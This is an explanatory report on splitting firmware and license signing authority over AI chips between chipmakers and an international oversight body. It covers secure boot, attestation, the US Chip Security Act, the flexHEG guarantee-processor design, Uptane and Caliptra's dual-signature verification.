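# Dividing signing authority over AI chips between chipmakers and a multilateral oversight body

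## AI chip firmware, signing keys and the case for dividing control

An AI chip is a processor built to do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Data centers buy these chips by the thousand and wire them into clusters. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best-known maker is the American company Nvidia. Each chip also has small control processors that run firmware, the low-level code that starts the chip, manages its memory and switches its functions on or off. On Nvidia's current data center GPUs, that firmware must carry Nvidia's digital signature. Dividing signing authority would add an international oversight body as a second signer, and the chip would need that body's approval before doing large-scale work.

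As of December 2026, no multilateral body is known to hold a signing key for AI chips, and no publicly documented chip requires such a body's signature. Chipmakers already have their own signing systems, and an oversight body would have to copy much of them.

### How a chip checks a signature

Suppose a chipmaker sells a chip to a data center operator abroad. Several governments have set up an oversight body by treaty, and they want to require its consent before any cluster of more than 10,000 such chips can run.

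When the chipmaker finishes a new version of the firmware, it first runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. One common function, SHA-384, always produces 384 bits. Changing a single bit of the firmware produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-384 hash, so the hash can stand in for the whole file.

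The chipmaker then signs the hash. It has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the signature is s = h^d mod N, where h is the hash in a standard padded format, d is the private key and N is a very large number that forms part of the public key. The chip calculates s^e mod N, where e is the other part of the public key, to recover h. It also hashes the firmware and compares the two results. If they agree, the file is intact and whoever signed it had d. A forger would have to work out d from N and e, and no practical way to do this is publicly known at the key sizes in use.

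A forger could still make a new pair of keys, sign bad firmware with the private key and attach the public one. So the chip needs a root key, a public key (or its hash) that it stores permanently and uses to check everything else. Chipmakers can put the root key in fuses, one-time programmable bits that the factory sets and nobody can unset. The code that does the first check must also be permanent, so it sits in the boot ROM, which is part of the silicon and runs before anything else. The boot ROM checks the first piece of firmware, that piece checks the next, and a failed check stops the startup. Engineers call this chain of checks secure boot.

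Secure boot keeps unauthorized firmware off the chip, but it gives an outsider no evidence of what the chip is running. Attestation provides that evidence. The chip hashes what it has loaded, puts the hashes into a report and signs the report with a key unique to that chip. Someone in another country can then check which firmware and settings the chip has.

In the example, the oversight body might sign a usage policy (a file of rules such as the 10,000-chip cap) or a license (an expiring permission for one chip to do a stated amount of work), but it would not sign firmware. This arrangement is still a proposal, in which the chip would hold the body's root key alongside the chipmaker's and refuse large-scale work without a valid signature from the body.

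### What current data center chips check

Nvidia's two recent generations of data center GPU, Hopper and Blackwell, already have secure boot and attestation. According to the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), secure boot lets only firmware signed by Nvidia run, and hardware blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

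The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the GPU's secure boot sequence. A dedicated security processor starts as soon as the GPU has power and boots from ROM. Once it is ready, the driver on the host computer sends it a message with the memory address of the next firmware image, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and an RSA signature. The security processor verifies the signature and starts the image, which then authenticates and launches the larger program that manages the GPU. Because the public key arrives with the firmware, the processor must already store something to check the key against. The documentation does not specify what this is, but chips usually use a root key, or its hash, stored in fuses or ROM.

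In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, outside researchers Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 works. They report that some systems have a separate controller, made by Microchip, which also authenticates the security processor's firmware. A second device checking the firmware does not mean that a second party must sign it, and neither this paper nor Nvidia's documents describe any outside party whose approval the firmware needs.

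Attestation on the H100 also depends on Nvidia. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses during manufacture. At startup, the chip combines a fused secret with hashes of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports, so altered firmware should yield a different key. Each report contains 64 measurement records. To check a report, a verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. A foreign regulator inspecting a chip this way today would therefore rely on Nvidia to establish the chip's identity, whether its certificates are still valid, and what its firmware measurements should be.

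Nertney and Mandakolathur also say the design is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank that favors on-chip controls, also says that Nvidia's firmware verification and rollback protection (the refusal of older versions) would probably fail against someone with physical access to the chip. The protection may still be good enough for a cloud customer worried about a prying host. An oversight body has a harder problem, because the person holding the chip may be the one who wants to defeat the check, and may have a state laboratory to do it in.

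### Why neither party alone would be widely accepted

Whoever signs the firmware controls what the chip does, including whether it enforces a usage policy. So the simplest way to impose the 10,000-chip cap would be to ask the chipmaker to write it into the firmware, without involving anyone else.

The first difficulty is that the chipmaker has a commercial incentive to be lenient with its customers, because it makes its money selling chips and a cap makes them worth less to the largest buyers. The second is the chipmaker's home government. In August 2025, about a week after Nvidia declared that its products contain no backdoors for remote access or control, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Nvidia and Kratsios may both have been truthful,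 but a buyer in a rival country would still notice that the government may later ask the company to change what it has promised.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) treats geopolitical leverage as the main objection to remote disablement, because many states will not accept another party having the power to switch chips off from afar. This suspicion has historical roots. CNAS recalls the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read private data.

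If the oversight body held the firmware key instead, it would have to write firmware, or at least judge it, for a chip whose internals only the designer fully knows. Gu and colleagues, most of whom are at IBM Research, met this difficulty when they studied the H100. They had to piece its design together from patents, driver code and intercepted traffic, and they still could not establish for certain which of two internal processors sets up the protected mode. When they read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers with protection on, 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what each one does.

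A treaty secretariat would start at a greater disadvantage than IBM. If it hired engineers and demanded the source code, the chipmaker would be handing its most valuable designs to a body that includes its competitors' governments, and each bug fix would wait for people who had not written the code. CNAS thinks the leading chip firms are uniquely placed to develop these mechanisms because they have the expertise and the core technology.

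Signing authority could therefore be split, with the chipmaker keeping the key for the firmware and the oversight body holding a second key for the rules. The second key would carry real authority. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, argues that whoever holds the license signing key is the governing authority, and that the choice of holder (a regulator, an escrow agent, or a set number of stakeholder representatives acting together) should be one of the basic assumptions of any such system. CNAS also acknowledges that creating a license could require the agreement of several parties, including governments and companies.

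*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that chipmakers might accept shared signing authority, since one multilateral standard is easier to meet than a separate set of rules for every market. That seems right once some requirement looks unavoidable, but until then, having no requirement at all is cheaper for them.

If the chipmaker's firmware checks the oversight body's signature, the chipmaker can sign firmware that skips the check. Even if a design requires both signatures, the chipmaker may therefore still have sole control, and most of the engineering problems in this field come from trying to prevent that.

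### Are on-chip controls premature?

Critics of on-chip controls say that advocates promise more than current engineering can deliver, and Ansari's survey supports much of this complaint. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most, such as trustworthy metering of a chip's work and enforcement in hardware, are also among the least mature. The surveyed mechanism closest to divided signing is a scheme in which a training run starts only after several parties have signed for it. Ansari puts it in the lowest class of maturity, "speculative". It has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, or what the chip should do when a signatory fails to respond.

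Other researchers Ansari cites are also skeptical. Sastry and colleagues call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, and colleagues say detailed checking of workloads through a chip's protected mode is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". Ansari repeats an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use.

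What needs to be controlled may change in that time. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the method weakens any rule that caps cluster size, like the one in the running example.

Proponents reply that much of the hardware is already on the market. CNAS points out that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple have many of the necessary features, and that some firms already sell operating licenses that let them deactivate certain functions remotely. It adds that an enclosure that can be opened can still be useful if opening it is expensive or likely to destroy the chip. Ansari accepts a similar standard from nuclear inspection, which aims to ensure that tampering leaves traces. Some designs try to supply the missing protection. The flexHEG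 proposal in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), for example, would put a separate security processor and the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes furthest, arguing that hardware governance is limited mainly by adoption and only secondarily by technical feasibility.

The proponents have the stronger case on the signatures themselves. Chips already verify a signature every time they start, and checking another takes very little extra circuitry. One published circuit that Ansari describes does it with about 40,000 transistors, on a class of chip that has 80 billion. Securing the hardware around the signature check is harder. A license for a set amount of computation needs a meter that the owner cannot falsify, and a root key is useful only if the owner cannot cut it out of the circuit. Nobody has yet shown an AI chip that resists a well-funded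 laboratory, so the claim that adoption is the main obstacle is too strong. CNAS itself says that existing mechanisms need significant hardening against well-resourced attackers, warns against rushing, and recommends starting with the least ambitious control on its list, a check of which country a chip is in.

### The US Chip Security Act

That least ambitious control is also the closest to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House, including Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, followed on 15 May, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The bill is meant to stop diversion, the smuggling of export-controlled chips to places such as China.

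As introduced, the bill would give the US Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" at the time, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, stresses that it prescribes no particular method, so even on-site inspection might qualify. Companies would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere other than the place named in its export license application. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, would wait for a feasibility study and a later review.

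One candidate method for locating a chip is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its own key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after time t is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer as long as the key stays inside the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining such a system, with several dozen servers, would cost under $1 million over several years.

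The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless objected to the mandates in March 2026, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that compulsory tracking would add vulnerabilities to the chips it is supposed to protect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the mandates, disputes the objection about feasibility. It says that prototypes already run on H100 chips and that Nvidia itself has described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop". Reuters reported, citing two sources with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centers.

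Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives, in private technical discussions with him, had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The article adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A sponsor's recollection of unrecorded remarks is weak evidence on its own, though it is consistent with the prototypes. The remarks also concerned only tracking, so they don't show whether Nvidia thinks a second signer is practical.

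In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills that might go into the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Hearings in early December over a national security scandal at Nvidia revived these efforts. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that chip measures could be included in a defense bill the president would have to sign. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending measures pass at up to 65%. That estimate covers several proposals, including limits on chipmaking equipment, so it is not a forecast for the Chip Security Act alone.

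Even if it passes, the Act would leave signing authority with chipmakers. It deals with where chips are and whether someone has diverted them, and does not provide for shared signing or a multilateral body. A chipmaker could comply fully with firmware that it alone signs, and would report to one country's commerce department.

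## Ways to divide the signatures

If the chipmaker and an oversight body each hold a signing key, someone must decide which files the body's key signs. There are four main options, and two events in the running example show how they differ. In the first, the chipmaker finds a security hole in its firmware and wants to fix it this week. In the second, the oversight body wants to lower the cap from 10,000 chips to 5,000.

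### Four arrangements

Under joint signing, the chipmaker and the body both sign the same firmware image, and the boot ROM rejects any image that lacks either signature. A security fix must wait for the body to examine it, and a new cap takes effect only after the chipmaker has written it into the code. The body can block a version that ignores the cap by refusing to sign it, but to detect one it needs the source code and a way to confirm that the image was built from that source. Without these, its signature does little except delay releases.

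In a firmware-and-policy split, the chipmaker signs the firmware, and the body signs the usage policies and licenses that the firmware reads. The chipmaker can then release a firmware fix on its own signature, and the body can release a new cap on cluster size on its own signature, as long as the firmware already has code to count the chips in a cluster. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a version for AI chips called offline licensing. After secure boot, the chip does no computation until it receives a license signed by one or more regulators, and it halts when it has used up the license's allowance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licenses to unlock functions of their chips. Because Intel both makes the chips and sells the licenses, the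 product is evidence that chip licensing works, but not that two parties can share control of it.

In a two-processor split, the chipmaker keeps the key for the firmware of the accelerator (the AI chip itself), and the body holds the key for a guarantee processor, a separate security processor that watches the accelerator's data traffic and enforces rules on it. The chipmaker can fix its own firmware and the body can change the cap without waiting for each other. Because the guarantee processor enforces the cap, the chipmaker can't remove it by rewriting the accelerator's firmware. This split requires extra hardware.

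Under states-only signing, a set of states signs every update and the chipmaker has no vote. The chipmaker would probably still write much of the code, as a contractor would, but neither the fix nor the new cap could take effect until the states signed it.

| Arrangement | Party | Can start alone | Can block | Needs to see before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint signing | Chipmaker | Nothing | Any firmware, including a new cap | The rule changes the body wants |
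| Joint signing | Oversight body | Nothing | Any firmware, including urgent fixes | Source code, and proof that the image comes from it |
| Firmware-and-policy split | Chipmaker | New firmware | New kinds of rule, by not writing code for them | The policy format its firmware must read |
| Firmware-and-policy split | Oversight body | Limits and licenses of kinds the firmware supports | Large-scale work, by withholding licenses | Evidence of who has the chips and what they do with them |
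| Two-processor split | Chipmaker | New accelerator firmware | Rules that need new data from the accelerator | How the guarantee processor connects to the accelerator |
| Two-processor split | Oversight body | Any rule the guarantee processor can check | Traffic to and from the accelerator | Guarantee processor code, and enough about the accelerator to interpret its traffic |
| States-only signing | Chipmaker | Nothing | Nothing by signature, though it can decline to write code | Nothing, since it does not sign |
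| States-only signing | Each state | Nothing, if all must sign | Any update, if all must sign | Full source code and the reason for each change |

### The flexHEG design

The most developed plan for a two-processor split is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple described it in an interim report in August 2024. A fuller three-part series, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, followed in April 2025.

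*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going into or out of the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can read them and can encrypt and sign whatever leaves. To enforce the 10,000-chip cap, the guarantee processors in a cluster could identify one another cryptographically and stop carrying traffic once the cluster had too many chips.

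If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs the device's reports. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses on it. The detection system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The guarantee processor needs a way to know what the accelerator is doing without relying on the chipmaker's word. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the owner's software declare each operation, and that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample and compare the results. They want the guarantee processor to be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip. If an accelerator misreported its work often enough, even a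 small sample would catch it. However, any hidden state inside the accelerator that affects its results would make the checks much harder, and the chipmaker knows the most about that state.

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would give the best security, but it would require the chipmaker's help and a lot of time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

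A faster route is to modify the network interface controller, the component that connects a server's chips to the network. Petrie and Aarne think outside engineers might do this for $10 million to $100 million, and that deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fit together easily. However, an attacker could detach a retrofitted part more easily. The existing controllers they suggest studying include Nvidia's own ConnectX and Amazon's Nitro. If the body's rules ran on a ConnectX that accepted only Nvidia's signature, Nvidia would still be the only signer despite the second processor.

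FlexHEG was meant to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. That date is now weeks away, and no publicly documented AI chip has a guarantee processor that takes its rules from outside signers.

### States as approvers

The rules in a flexHEG device are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so whoever can sign that firmware can change the rules. The design does not specify who should sign, and the signer could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic version for a treaty. A small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update, and the factory installs their public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly. Updates expire, for example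 after three months, so that owners cannot keep old rules forever. The chipmaker is not an approver, so this version applies states-only signing to the guarantee processor, but the chipmaker can still sign the accelerator's firmware.

The check is simple, and Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for it. The guarantee processor hashes the update and goes through the attached signatures one by one. It ignores any from a signer who is not on its list and any second signature from the same signer. It accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. If all n approvers must agree, k equals n.

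Requiring unanimity protects each approver from the others, but it lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are. Adding approvers makes this problem worse and slows the process. Smaller states have little reason to join a system that gives them no say, so Aarne and Petrie suggest a bloc of them could act as one approver.

The alternative is to require only k of n votes. A state can then block an update only if it holds at least n − k + 1 votes, which leaves the others short of k. With nine votes and a threshold of six, that means four. (Aarne and Petrie put the figure at n − k, which is one too few, because a state with three votes would leave the others with exactly the six they need.) A major state without a blocking share would have reason to worry that the others could pass a rule slowing down a type of chip used mainly in that state, or threaten to do so to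 make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on something close to a veto. They add that large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate votes of their own, which is one way a chipmaker could regain a share of signing authority.

The signature threshold can vary by action. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to change a parameter within a set range. Lowering the cap from 10,000 to 5,000 could then be quick, while removing the code that counts chips would be hard. For operating licenses, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states be enough, so switching off someone's chips would require all of those states to refuse.

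It is not obvious that states should have this power at all. FlexHEG can also work in a verification-only form, in which the device reports on what its owner has done but blocks nothing, and Aarne and Petrie think an agreement of that kind would probably be more stable. They use a simple model of two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state and winning an AI race is worth W, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let p be the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking it pays when

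W(1 − p)q > 1.

If W is 1.5 and p is 0.1, a state gains by defecting only if q is above about 0.74. Enforced rules may raise q, because a state that can secretly defeat the rules on its own chips can race ahead while its rival's chips still obey them. With verification only, the rival can respond as soon as it detects the breach. Aarne and Petrie see an exception where a few hours of rule-breaking could be decisive, though they do not find that plausible at present.

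The conclusion is sensitive to W, which is a guess. At W = 2, the threshold drops to about 0.56, slightly above even odds. But the worry about one-sided failure does not depend on the exact numbers, and applies to any arrangement in which signatures control what a rival's chips can do.

### One processor from each bloc

If two blocs cannot agree on a guarantee processor that both trust, each could supply its own. Aarne and Petrie sketch a variant in which all traffic passes through two processors that follow the same specification, one designed and manufactured by each bloc. If their outputs differ, the device locks. A backdoor in one processor would achieve nothing unless the other had the same backdoor. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed that the blocs would not collude.

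Doubling the processors might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the system's cost, which Aarne and Petrie do not consider fatal. The part that compares the outputs is a harder problem, since a bloc that controlled it could make any two outputs appear to match. Both blocs would have to trust the enclosure around that part. The proposed solution is to nest several enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

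Aarne and Petrie leave aside the engineering details, which could be troublesome. Two independent designs will have slightly different clocks, so one might treat a license as expired a moment before the other does. The specification would need to set a tolerance for such disagreements. A mismatch also locks the device whatever its cause, so either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers, which gives each bloc a veto even if neither ever signs a license.

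A cheaper idea is for each bloc to build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, since each has a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie reject having each bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use it to restrict its rival.

### Approving each workload

The body could also sign individual computing jobs, which are much narrower than a policy or a general license. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe workload approval, in which a verifier checks each job in advance and chips run it only with a valid signature. They rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take two to five years to develop, perhaps using flexHEG hardware. Workload approval resembles the scheme in Ansari's survey in which several parties sign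 for a training run, but it covers every job.

This would give the body very fine control. In the running example, it could allow a 12,000-chip weather simulation and refuse a 9,000-chip training run that it considered dangerous. But to tell them apart, it might need to see the developer's algorithms, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. AI companies guard those about as closely as chipmakers guard their designs. The body would also have to keep up with every job in every data center it covered.

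One way to reduce the load is to approve types of work in advance. For example, an international authority could certify running the Llama 70B language model on a particular Nvidia server and issue the exact chip-level code for it. Chips would run only code from the approved list. Scher and Thiergart give this the same rating and the same two to five years. Advance approval would suit a company that runs a few finished models all day, but researchers who change their code every hour would find it close to unusable.

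*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, already requires accelerators in its most protected areas to check signatures on all the code they run, including the small programs that make up a workload. Signing each program separately is not enough, because a compromised host computer could combine harmless programs into a harmful job. The specification therefore suggests that firmware also check that the programs run in an approved order. An oversight body that approved workloads would face the same problem, though the specification is about an organization protecting its own secrets and does not involve a treaty body.

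The body could instead review workloads after they run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that sign certificates recording which code and data produced a result. A "compliance-locked" chip could combine these certificates with offline licensing, so that an owner whose certificates showed a breach would not get the next license. The body would learn of a breach only after it happened, but jobs would not have to wait for its approval.

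### Uptane, a working system with two signers

Carmakers already use a system that resembles the firmware-and-policy split. A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run parts such as the brakes and door locks and receive software updates over the air. In *Securing Software Updates for Automobiles*, Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos (2016) argued that existing update systems relied on digital signatures but did not account for an attacker who broke into the server distributing the updates. They proposed Uptane, which is now a published standard. According to Uptane's website, several major automakers have adopted it, which will put it in millions of vehicles, and it is part of Automotive Grade Linux, a shared software platform for cars.

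Uptane divides signing between two servers, which it calls repositories. The image repository's signatures confirm that the software is authentic. People run this repository, keep its most important keys offline, and might add new images every two weeks or every month. The director repository's signatures specify which software each vehicle may install. It runs automatically and signs a new list for each car that requests one, so its everyday keys have to be online.

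An update begins when the car sends the director a signed list of its installed software. The director looks up the car in a database, determines which images it should have and whether any of them conflict, and signs instructions that include a hash of each image. The car then fetches the image repository's signed description of the same images. Under the Uptane standard, the car's main update unit must check that the director's instructions match the repository's description, and that the downloaded image matches both, before the car installs anything.

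An attacker who steals only the director's online keys cannot introduce new software into a unit that makes both checks, but can still misuse genuine software, for example by choosing versions that do not work together. An attacker with only the image repository's keys can sign a malicious image, but the car will not install it unless the director lists it. An attacker with both sets of keys can run any software on the car, though the standard's threat model assumes that no attacker has both.

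Uptane's deployment guide nevertheless warns that losing the image repository's keys could let attackers run software of their choice, and treats this as much more serious than losing the director's keys. This is probably because the director chooses automatically among the images that the image repository offers, so it may approve a malicious one that no person has checked. An oversight body that automatically approved whatever the chipmaker released would have the same weakness.

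The guide also describes units that are too weak to check both signatures, so they check only the director's. An attacker with the director's key and access to the car's internal network can load malicious software onto these units. AI chips also contain several processors, and one that checked only one signature could be vulnerable to the same attack.

Uptane is an easier case than an AI chip in two respects. The automaker sets up both repositories, so the division protects the automaker from thieves but protects no one from the automaker. The standard also does not cover physical tampering, which an oversight body has to take seriously.

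The two schemes also differ in what the second party signs. Uptane's director specifies the exact image that a car may install. In the basic firmware-and-policy split, the body signs a cap or a license but does not specify which firmware will read it. Somebody with only the chipmaker's key could therefore sign firmware that ignores the body's caps and licenses.

Uptane also supports joint signing, in which an automaker can require several parties, such as two suppliers, to sign the same description of an image before a car accepts it. That makes sense for brake-controller software that both suppliers helped to write. A treaty body is harder to imagine in the same role, because it would have to read every release of a GPU's firmware.

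### The reference arrangement

The firmware-and-policy split is the best reference for working out in detail how shared control would operate. Each party signs only what it understands, so neither has to do the other's job.

It is also the closest to existing hardware. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might be enough to make current accelerators seek regular authorization from a manufacturer or regulator, although physical attacks would remain a problem. A two-processor split needs new or modified hardware, and states-only signing would require governments to approve every bug fix.

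The reference arrangement is not the most secure of the four. A guarantee processor that the chipmaker could not reprogram would protect the body much better, and if such processors become available, a treaty should probably use them. In the reference arrangement, the body still needs a way to stop the chipmaker from signing firmware that removes the body's rules. One option, borrowed from joint signing, is to require the body's countersignature on only the small piece of firmware that checks policies and licenses. That piece might be short enough for outsiders to read in full, and it would change much less often than the rest.

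## How a chip checks two signatures at startup

In the reference arrangement, only the small piece of firmware that reads usage policies and licenses might need both signatures. In a published design for data center chips, including GPUs, two parties sign the same firmware and the chip verifies both signatures before running it.

The design is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, which is a small block of circuitry and code that starts first inside a chip and checks what loads after it. It began in the Open Compute Project, through which data center companies share hardware designs, and is now hosted by the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group. It should take up less than a square millimeter of a large chip. The two signers are the chipmaker and the owner, the company that bought the chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, in its draft of revision 2.1, aims to let the chipmaker vouch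 that the firmware is genuine and the owner ensure that the chip accepts only updates the owner has authorized. The draft calls this method "dual signature verification of equal imposition".

### The hashes and the manifest

Caliptra uses one 384-bit hash for each party. The factory burns the chipmaker's hash into fuses, and the owner's can go in after the chip has shipped. Storing hashes instead of keys saves a lot of fuses, because the longest public key that Caliptra accepts is 2,592 bytes, or 20,736 bits. The keys arrive with the firmware.

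The firmware comes with a three-part manifest. The preamble holds the public keys and the signatures. The header holds the security version number and a hash of the table of contents. The table of contents lists two programs, a short one that runs first and the main runtime firmware, and gives the size, memory address and SHA-384 hash of each.

Each party signs only the header, which is about 160 bytes long, but this protects everything else too. If someone changes one bit of the runtime firmware, its hash no longer matches the table of contents. If they change the table to match, the table no longer matches the header, and if they then change the header, both signatures fail.

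### The order of checks

At a cold start, Caliptra's boot ROM does the following:

1. It hashes the chipmaker's list of public keys, compares the result with the fuses, and confirms that the key in use is on the list.
2. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the stored owner hash.
3. It confirms that the chipmaker has not revoked the key in use.
4. It hashes the header and verifies the chipmaker's signature, then the owner's.
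5. It compares the table of contents with the hash in the header.
6. It compares each of the two programs with its hash in the table of contents.
7. It compares the security version number with the version floor.

The chipmaker's signature stops just before a 40-byte field that holds the owner's validity dates for the chip's certificates, so the owner can fill in those dates after the chipmaker has signed. The owner's signature includes that field. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification instead describes a single hash of the header for both signatures, so anyone adapting the design would have to determine which description is correct.

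If any check fails at a cold start, Caliptra records an error code, wipes the secret keys from its working memory and does not run the firmware. The rest of the chip can then reset Caliptra and try another firmware file. If an update to a running chip fails, the chip keeps using its current firmware. An oversight body that refused to sign an update would therefore block the change but would not stop the chip. An update must also use the same owner keys as the last cold start, so no one can change the second signer while the chip is running.

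All of this concerns Caliptra's own firmware. An AI chip also runs many other programs, which would probably include the code that reads usage policies. In passive mode, Caliptra mainly records the hashes of those programs. An oversight body would need subsystem mode, in which Caliptra also authenticates them and signals when each may run.

In that mode, Caliptra uses a second signed list, which can hold the hashes of up to 127 programs. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* specifies that the chip checks the chipmaker's signature on this list only if a certain flag is on. According to an earlier comparison of firmware specifications from CHIPS Alliance, the chipmaker can waive its signature this way, but the owner's is always required. Each entry also has a flag that, when set, makes the chip skip that program's hash check. The owner's signature covers this flag, so a body in the owner's position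 could refuse to sign any list that set it for the policy-reading code.

### Who supplies the second key

Caliptra gets the owner's hash from another processor on the same chip, the Manufacturer Control Unit. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, the control unit's ROM reads the fuses, selects which owner hash to use, writes it into a Caliptra register, and only then signals Caliptra to load firmware. If the chip has a locked ownership record, the hash comes from that record. Otherwise it usually comes from the fuses.

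CHIPS Alliance publishes a reference version of this ROM, but each company that builds a chip supplies its own. The chipmaker therefore writes the code that identifies the second signer to the chip. A dishonest chipmaker could write that code to pass along the hash of a key it had made itself, and Caliptra could not detect the substitution.

The chipmaker or the owner can also leave the owner hash blank, as all zeros. According to CHIPS Alliance's architecture document, the ROM then skips the comparison in step 2. The ROM still verifies an owner signature in step 4, but it uses whatever owner key came in the file, so a signature made with a forger's own key would pass. Under the ROM specification, which does not mention this exception, every mismatch fails.

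Leaving the slot blank by default makes sense for a commercial product, since many buyers don't want to sign firmware. With the same default for an oversight body, a chip that nobody had set up properly would run without oversight. A blank hash for the body's key should therefore block large-scale work. Caliptra's attestation reports include the owner's key hash and whether the fuses contain one, so an outsider could at least spot a blank slot.

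### An oversight body in the owner's place

The simplest adaptation would give the owner's slot to the oversight body. The chip's real owner would then lose its say over firmware, unless the design added a third slot. In the Open Compute Project's specification for transferring ownership of a device, Hillier and Zhang, both of Nvidia, acknowledge that a tenant renting hardware might need a similar third layer of signatures, but they leave it for later.

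CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* treats the second signer as the chip's owner rather than an oversight body. The specification has to work for customers who resell chips, lose keys and send broken hardware back for repair. By default, a new chip recognizes only the chipmaker's keys. The first party to install an owner key becomes the owner, an approach known as trust on first use. In one mode, the chip does not keep the owner's key after it loses power. The specification presents it as an advantage that owners do not have to burn their keys permanently into fuses.

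The biggest problem for an oversight body would be a command called DOT_OVERRIDE. The chip issues a random number, the chipmaker signs it, and the chip erases the owner's keys and returns to its default state. Hillier and Zhang want this for repairs, when an owner has lost the key to unlock the device. They suggest that chipmakers could let owners turn the override off, but chipmakers don't have to. If a treaty relied on this mechanism unchanged, the chipmaker could erase the oversight body's keys from any chip in its workshop, and perhaps from any chip whose operator was willing to pass along the signed number.

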